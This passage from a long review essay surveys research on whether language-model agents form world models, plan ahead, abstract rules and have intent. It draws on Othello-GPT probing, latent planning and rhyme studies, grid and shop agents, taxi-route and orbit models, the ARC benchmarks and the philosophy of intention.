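To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues altered the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mismatches per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average after the edit was 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because they never occur.

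Linear probes had misread more than 20% of squares at every layer in these experiments. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model tracks squares as "mine" and "yours", which swap after every move, rather than as black and white. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, and adding the direction for "mine" to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits had. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white, so a failed probe proves little about whether a model has the information.

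But Othello-GPT does not always need its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it also learned simpler rules for positions where nearly every empty square is legal. Edits to the internal board still changed its late-game predictions correctly, so the model seems to use both methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the modelling with larger and more varied language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also concluded in favour of an internal board.

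These results contradict the imitation argument's claim that a model trained on correlations learns only correlations. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it learned to track the board. But tracking a board is not the same as deciding what to do. The training games were random, so looking ahead or preferring one legal move to another would not have improved Othello-GPT's predictions.

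### Planning the next words

An agent that acts for the sake of an outcome has to represent something that hasn't happened yet. Language models are a convenient place to look for such representations, because writing sometimes requires choosing a word to suit one that comes later.

Some researchers count any readable information about future output as planning. On this definition, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, found limited plans in a model with three billion parameters. They used the model's activations at a paragraph break to reconstruct the next paragraph about as well as if they had seen its first five tokens. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, similarly used a decoder to predict the positions of foraging agents at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. These agents were small recurrent networks trained by reinforcement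 learning, not foundation models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to this definition. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future output would be very predictable, but it wouldn't have to plan. A forager with regular habits would also be predictable without having to plan. Pochinkov and colleagues themselves warn that a complex probe may infer plans that are not there.

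Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write down, by what a representation causes. A model plans for a word or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

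When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the representation did not affect the word before the name, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called.

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, and the correct article depends on the noun. They examined the models' internal computation using transcoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's computation in terms of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to stand for a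 single concept.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written "an" or "accountant". These features activate others that promote the word "accountant", and those in turn activate features that promote "an". The model then writes "an accountant".

When a model had correctly predicted "an", the researchers then set the planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When it had wrongly predicted "a", they raised the features to five times their usual strength, which greatly increased the probability of "an". Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the more common article and the models produce it by default.

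Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, since the two words often occur together. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as good. The planning features therefore act largely through intermediate features that select the article. The models also planned in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which requires "is" before "1". This is evidence that the model doesn't simply treat "an accountant" as one long word.

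The ability grew with size. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a failure to work out what was coming doesn't explain their errors. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

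This is good evidence of planning in the defined sense, over about two words. It is less clear whether the planning extends further.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found planning over a whole line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them changed the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the new line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, although the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at.

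Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in the Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 opening lines and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to plan little at the start of the line. Near the end, it retrieved the sound of the first line's last word and used it to produce a matching word.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted those for another. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so forward planning was present. The rest of the line also changed, but the new wording did not lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers cut off the last word and asked the model for the new rhyme, it did no better after the altered line than after the original one. In a small minority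 of couplets, the researchers found features in the larger models that looked more promising, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines where the rhyme takes effect in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the start of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other poem's rhyme in 63% of trials at the most effective layer, though the rate varied widely across the five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, and the rhyme information at the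 line break seems to have been an unused by-product of processing that word.

A researcher using only a probe would have drawn the same conclusion about all three models and been wrong about two of them. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Even in Gemma, the experiment shows only that the information at the line break helps determine the rhyme. It doesn't test whether the model writes the rest of the line to fit that rhyme.

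### An agent's map of its surroundings

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that chose actions and saw the results, which none of the models above did. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls, moving one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and the prompt showed the whole grid as text.

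A nonlinear probe reconstructed an approximate map from the model's activations just before the model started to reason about its move. The probe identified about 75% of cells correctly, and its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true locations, but it was poor at placing walls. A linear probe got only 39% of cells right in 11×11 grids, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But they gave the probe each cell's coordinates as extra inputs alongside the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which can't combine activations and coordinates to identify a particular cell as the goal in one grid but not in another, so it would have failed even if the map were stored in a simple form.

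The researchers then checked the agent's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves lay on a shortest path to the goal according to that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. This suggests that many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence that the agent acts on the decoded map is weaker than it looks. If it did, that map should account for its moves better than the real grid does. The decoded map does slightly worse, since about 87% of the moves were correct on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues point out that the decoding forces a blurred location into a single cell, and that the fit improves when they allow several candidate locations for the agent and the goal. But with more candidates, more moves count as correct, however the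 agent chose them. The 57.9% figure also needs a comparison with chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

The researchers also decoded plans. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time from activations before the model reasoned, and 66% of the time from activations afterward. The earlier activations were more informative about sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder still got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because the agent often walks in straight lines. Reasoning also reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to selecting an action.

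Interventions did not confirm that the agent uses the map. In preliminary tests, the agent's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the action. Doing this at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Changing one layer at a time had no effect at the positions where the probe had read the map.

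### When an agent picks the worse action

A map shows an agent where things are, but to choose well the agent must also compare what its actions would lead to. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the future reward expected from taking it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values in GPT-OSS-20B and in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

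In one grid task, the agent moved through a 5×5 grid and could see only the four neighbouring cells. Each prompt listed everything it had seen so far. Success rates ranged from 13% to 58%, and in 33% to 81% of attempts the agent at some point alternated between the same two actions. Linear probes read more than 96% of cells correctly for the models with reported figures, so poor knowledge of the map was not the obvious cause of the failures.

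Luo and colleagues gave each of the four possible moves a value based on the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe to predict these values from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then compared the move the probe ranked highest with the move the agent preferred.

The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The researchers compared pairs of products that the agent might click on. To estimate the value of a click, they ran the agent 40 times from that point and averaged the rewards. A linear probe then had to pick the better click from the model's activations for the two products.

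| Model | Grid: both right | Grid: only the probe right | Shop: both right | Shop: only the probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 39.8% |

The reverse, where the agent chose the better action but the probe did not identify it, occurred in only 0.1% to 1.8% of states in the grid and 8.3% to 12.7% in the shop. Luo and colleagues interpret the results as value-policy dissociation, meaning that the model represents which action is better but often takes the other one.

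Some moves scored as wrong may not have been mistakes. The prompt told the agent that an unknown cell might be free or blocked, but the researchers' measure treated such cells as free. A cautious agent could reasonably prefer a longer path through cells it had already seen. However, caution can't explain walking back and forth, and it isn't relevant to the shop.

### Could the probe be computing the answer?

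The result depends on the probe having read a value that the model computed. But the prompt contained everything needed to calculate the grid values, and the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so the probe itself might have learned to work out the best move from the model's representation of the map.

In the grid, the probe is less likely to have done the calculation itself, because it was linear and a shortest path around obstacles isn't a weighted sum of which cells are blocked. The probe also did well where obstacles forced a detour, while a simple rule based on straight distance to the goal failed there. A related probe, which predicted the distance to the goal from every cell, became much more accurate in the middle and later layers. If the probe were doing all the calculation, it should do almost as well wherever the map is available. But the activations at the last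 token may take several layers to gather the map from the rest of the prompt, which could also explain the improvement. And even a linear probe can combine thousands of activations into something that the network never represented as a value.

Luo and colleagues compared their probes with only two simple rules: the distance rule in the grid and word overlap between product and request in the shop. A stricter test would use a control task with random labels, the same probe on an untrained network, or a small classifier that sees the map itself.

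The shop results are more open to doubt. The probe was trained on the rewards of thousands of simulated purchases, and the model saw none of those rewards when it made its choice. The activations may encode only the information needed for a good decision, such as how well a product's price and colour match the request, and the probe may have learned how to weigh that information from the rewards. The researchers also kept only states where the agent, sampled repeatedly, had clicked on different products, so its policy was already divided. Together, the figures imply that the agent picked the better product only about half of the time.

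Interventions provide some independent evidence. Luo and colleagues first changed the activations just enough to alter the value the probe read, which had little effect on the agent's preferences at any layer. Larger changes in the same direction affected preferences at some layers, but not consistently. The best direction for reading the value is therefore not the one that mainly controls the action.

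A method called Natural Value Transport worked better. For the grid, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They recorded how the decoded values and the activations differed within each pair, and fitted a rule that converts a desired change in values into a change in activations. Applied in the later layers, these changes pushed the agent towards the action that the probe favoured. Random changes of the same size and scrambled versions of the rule did not do so consistently.

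The researchers also used this method during whole tasks, with the probe deciding which action to favour. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Each model was tested on 100 maps, so the smaller gains could be partly chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from a program that replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated best. In the shop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1, and the other two models improved less.

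These gains show that the activations contain enough information for better decisions than the agents made, and that the later layers can respond to it. They don't show whether the model or the probe computed the values, because the researchers trained the probe on the right answers and used it to set the direction of every push. The safest conclusion is that the information was accessible and the policy used it poorly.

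### Predicting and choosing

These studies are evidence against the claim that the models learned only correlations between inputs and outputs. Changing one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board makes the model predict legal moves for the new position, and removing a model's representation of "accountant" changes the word it writes just before "accountant" would have appeared. Associations between past and next words alone give no reason to expect either result.

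An agent can represent the value of an action without using it to decide what to do. Finding that value in the agent's activations therefore does not show that the agent acts for the sake of it. We also cannot conclude from a bad move that the agent lacked the information to make a good one.

The way developers train agents may help to explain the gap. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a text game about finding and handling household objects. One kind of training rewarded it for predicting what it would observe next, and another rewarded it for completing tasks. The researchers then compared how each changed the model's weights. Both changes responded to largely the same features of the situation, but they affected the layers' outputs in nearly independent directions. Task success did not fall when the researchers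 removed the part of the task-training change that lay along the 500 main output directions of the prediction-training change. A model could plausibly predict well and choose badly if the two abilities use the same information but affect the outputs in different directions. Xu and colleagues did not look at action values, so this is only a possible explanation for what Luo and colleagues found.

The two abilities are still connected. On unfamiliar tasks, the original model succeeded 15.6% of the time. Prediction training, with no reward for success, raised this to 31.8%. Task training alone raised it to 71.9%, and task training after prediction training raised it to 81.8%.

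## Abstraction: whether agents find the rule behind the cases

People who say that agents only imitate decision-making also deny that agents have abstractions. Abstraction covers two abilities. State abstraction means ignoring differences between histories that leave the same possibilities open, such as the different routes two drivers took to the same junction. Rule abstraction means working out a general rule from a few examples and applying it to cases that look different. For example, someone who sees the top and bottom shapes disappear from two pictures can remove the top and bottom shapes from a third, whatever size and colour its shapes are.

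### Good predictions without abstraction

A system can predict well without either ability. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and may use any column that isn't full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the state of the game is seven numbers between 0 and 1,000.

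A program that names columns at random has no state abstraction, because it doesn't count the discs, and it hasn't learned the rule that a full column takes no more. But its next move is almost always legal, because a move can be illegal only when a column is full, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the possible states.

Checking single moves can't expose this program, because most states allow the same next moves. Suppose column 1 has room for one more disc in one state and for two in another. Dropping one disc there is legal in both states, but dropping two is legal only in the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them.

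Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. To test compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they take two histories that lead to different states and check whether the model identifies the continuations legal after only one. The random program treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test but finds none of the distinguishing continuations.

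### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each route lists the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions, and the models never saw a map. One model trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks through the streets.

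All three models did very well on the usual measures. Their preferred next turn was legal almost every time, and 96% to 99% of the routes they produced between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases.

The new tests gave much worse results. The researchers also tried detours, replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones but always leaving a valid route to the destination.

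| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A model with state abstraction would continue from the new intersection after a detour, because how it got there makes no difference. The models trained on shortest routes often couldn't do this, even though a probe could read the current location from their activations. Their low distinction scores are weaker evidence that they lack state abstraction, because the test counts a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. Training on shortest routes teaches a model to give wasteful turns a low probability,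 so a turn could fall below 1% even if the model has learned that the street exists.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. Even the map from the model trained on random walks had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, the researchers randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes, as often as the model made mistakes. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the model's false streets.

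However, that model still coped 97% of the time when it faced detours at half of its turns. An incoherent map can be good enough for most trips, and varied training made the model much more robust. The same pattern appeared in Othello. A model trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. A model trained on synthetic games did well at matching such openings and played nearly perfect games despite the forced moves.

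### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from new data rather than which moves it allows next. Any learner with little data has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can infer a lot about a new planet from a few measurements, because the laws rule out most possibilities. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have the same advantage when trained on a little data about a related quantity.

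The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The fine-tuned model predicted the forces poorly.

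In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the answers came from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

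Models trained on Othello games seem to group together boards that allow the same legal next moves, which is all that pretraining required of them. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent need not distinguish situations that its tasks never test. But what the models had learned was still useful for other tasks. After further training to say which colour had more discs, a transformer pretrained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't seen the game before.

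*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant bins, and the trained model had only partly learned which bins were close together. It therefore could not reliably compute the distance on which gravity depends.

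Liu and colleagues gave their transformers plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What a network represented then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With two positions, the reverse was true.

The ellipse is an abstraction too. Kepler described planetary orbits this way long before Newton explained them, and the networks that used ellipses made better long-range predictions. A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute something like the force, because over a short time step Δt

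next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and acceleration is force divided by mass. So a transformer can represent the force when its design rules out the easier method of continuing a curve. The evidence comes from probes, though, so it doesn't establish that the network would apply the force to new tasks, which is where the earlier model failed.

### From small models to general agents

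Both groups studied small networks trained on one kind of sequence. Their results show that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying rule, much as CausaLab's agents could predict a crystal's frequency without recovering the whole mechanism. These studies don't measure how often this happens in agents that were trained on physics textbooks and can write a route-finding program.

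In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on a small scale, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same seating as "Ann is in seat 1 and Cat is in seat 3", so the same further statements can follow either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction.

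In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force on it at ten of those times. The models had to fill in the other values, and they mostly did poorly. A solver who suspected gravity could have found each missing value by multiplying a known one by the planet's squared distance from the sun at that time, then dividing by the squared distance at the time of the missing value. But the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, and the models had to write out hundreds of small numbers. They may have failed to connect the task with a law they could state, or made arithmetic mistakes. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

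Training data matter more than model size in the taxi and Othello results. Present agents learn from data far more varied than a list of taxi routes, which should help them. But much of what people write records things done properly, as the shortest routes do, and contains fewer examples of recovering from a strange position. Reinforcement learning can supply those examples, since an agent that practises has to deal with its own mistakes.

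### Finding the rules of an unfamiliar game

The orbit and taxi models were each trained on millions of examples of one system, but rule abstraction requires an agent to infer a rule from only a few. The best-known test of this is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns one grid into the other in each pair, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

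Scores on these puzzles have risen quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set and reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 53% of the original puzzles but only 3% of the new ones in May 2025. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a score of 95.8% on the harder set for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified that score.

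*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, which replaces the puzzles with interactive games. The agent sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Its instructions are to win, but they don't explain how the game works or what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out what its actions do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a rule that fits only one layout is unlikely to keep working.

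*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of ability with a world model: predicting one step, simulating several steps to compare plans, and revising the model when its predictions fail. The taxi models excelled at one-step prediction. ARC-AGI-3 requires all three, because an agent's first guess about a new game will often be wrong.

The scoring penalises trial and error. An agent's score for each level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. The score is capped for agents that do better than the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The designers also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

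Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline is fairly demanding because it comes from people who completed the level. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports. Another of Mowshowitz's November posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent would score 79% if it finished every level with about an eighth more actions than the baseline, but it could also reach that average by playing most games extremely well and failing the rest.

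GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. That score reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can make a large difference. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an early trial in which researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. The model could handle the first game once people had supplied a suitable strategy, which is a lesser achievement than finding one. The 100% score doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed, so the standard scores are better evidence of what the models can work out for themselves.

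High scores could also come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with the earlier puzzles, because developers can generate millions of them and train on the solutions. It points to a reasoning transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt gave no colour code and didn't mention ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the November scores. Training on similar games could still have taught the models many common mechanics. But people also bring ideas about walls, gravity and moving objects to a new game, and an agent still has to discover which of them apply.

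### Right answers from unintended rules

An agent can solve a puzzle with a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. To study this, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced these simpler puzzles partly because the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to be informative.

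In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the answer and the rule behind it. The researchers classified these rules, and rules people had given in an earlier study, as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude found it. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude proposed finding the numbers that occurred least often and returning the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

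Given the puzzles as text and access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of both o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers.

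The comparison is also uneven, because people saw coloured pictures and the models were given numbers. A solver given only numbers could reasonably consider their order. Gemini did abstract a general rule for the shapes, but the rule relies on a feature that the designers regard as arbitrary, and it could stop working if someone swapped the colour codes. In preliminary experiments on the original ARC and ARC-AGI-2, the team found signs that models do depend on the standard numbering.

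The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule and the answer agreed in more than 90% of the cases they checked, but a model could produce an answer in one way and describe it in another. Across three runs on 48 puzzles, each model's rules received the same classification every time for only a little over half the puzzles. The 27% is therefore better read as a tendency than as the share of puzzles that o3 can't solve properly.

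When the models saw pictures instead of text, they often found the rule but failed to apply it, so their scores alone understated their ability. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced a correct grid for 5.8%.

Another way to check whether a model has found the rule is to test it on more cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tried, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It was good at finding the centre of something (83% of grids correct) and poor at counting (33%) and at judging whether things were the same or different (36%).

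Many of these failures probably come from partial rules that work for only some grids, but others may be slips. A model that found every rule but had a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten test grids in only about 35% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with just 18 million parameters from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and in 58% when trained on 24. The network could learn most of the rules with more data, but rarely from three examples.

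### Rules inside the network

Models might represent puzzles by their underlying rules even when they make mistakes. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, then compared the activations across puzzles. In early layers, puzzles with similar layouts tended to have similar activations. In the middle layers, the similarity depended more on what the solver had to do, such as recolour, remove or move objects.

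At the strongest layer, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle that needed the same operation than to those of one that needed a different operation 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 71.6%. Grouping them by ConceptARC's own concepts instead gave 64.5%. The model seems to have formed abstractions that follow operations more closely than the spatial ideas the designers had in mind. The researchers point out that this is a correlation. They haven't yet changed these activations to see whether the model would apply a different operation.

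Yang, Campbell and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head that Llama3-70B uses to infer abstract rules (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. To see how the three kinds work together, suppose the prompt is "cat dog cat, sun key sun, cup hat" and the model has to supply the next word.

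In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with a variable that depends only on its relation to the other words, so "cat dog cat" and "sun key sun" both become A B A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use this pattern to predict that A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word A stands for in the current group, such as "cup", and output it.

A pattern of variables applies to any words, whereas a stored association between "cat" and "dog" would not help with "cup" and "hat". Yang and colleagues argue that this helps to settle an old dispute over whether reasoning requires symbols or can come from neural networks, because a network has developed something like symbols through training. This is direct evidence against the view that language models have no abstractions. It does not establish whether the same mechanism handles "inside" and "outside",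 or the rules of a game that an agent has to discover by playing, because those rules depend on more than which items repeat.

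## Intent: what it would take for an agent to have it

A program that forecasts storms might have a perfect causal model of the weather and make its forecasts without aiming to make anything happen. An agent could therefore have causal models and abstractions but no intent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. Someone may intend to write a book review next week, open the book today with the intention of writing the review, and open it intentionally. People who say that foundation-model agents lack intent could be denying any of these, but the dispute is mostly about further intention, the outcome an agent acts to bring about.

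### What intent is not

Behaviour can reliably lead to a useful result without any intent. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the larva as an example of low-level agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. On such a scale, there is no sharp boundary between goal-like behaviour and fuller forms of agency.

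An agent doesn't intend everything it knowingly causes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, but destroying the car is only a side effect. Everyday use of the word "intentionally" doesn't always follow this distinction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. We would say that he poisons the people inside intentionally, although he never intended to harm them.

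Intent in this sense also doesn't require a conscious feeling of purpose. An experienced driver can change gear to slow the car while thinking about something else. *AI and World Models* (2026) doesn't distinguish intent from that feeling when it denies that language models contain any "beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence". The paper accepts models' denials that they have awareness or subjective intentions, but it also suggests that developers trained them to give these denials, which would make the denials poor evidence either way.

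Finally, philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that a model's words have this property because the model produces them from internal states that map onto the world. The paper points out that this argument would not show that the model does the mapping intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them.

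### Intentions as parts of plans

People often plan what they will do in advance. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions are typically parts of such plans, which guide later conduct and coordinate a person's activities over time. For this reason, a person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, which is not required of desires. A person can want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because the whole plan could not succeed if the person's beliefs were true.

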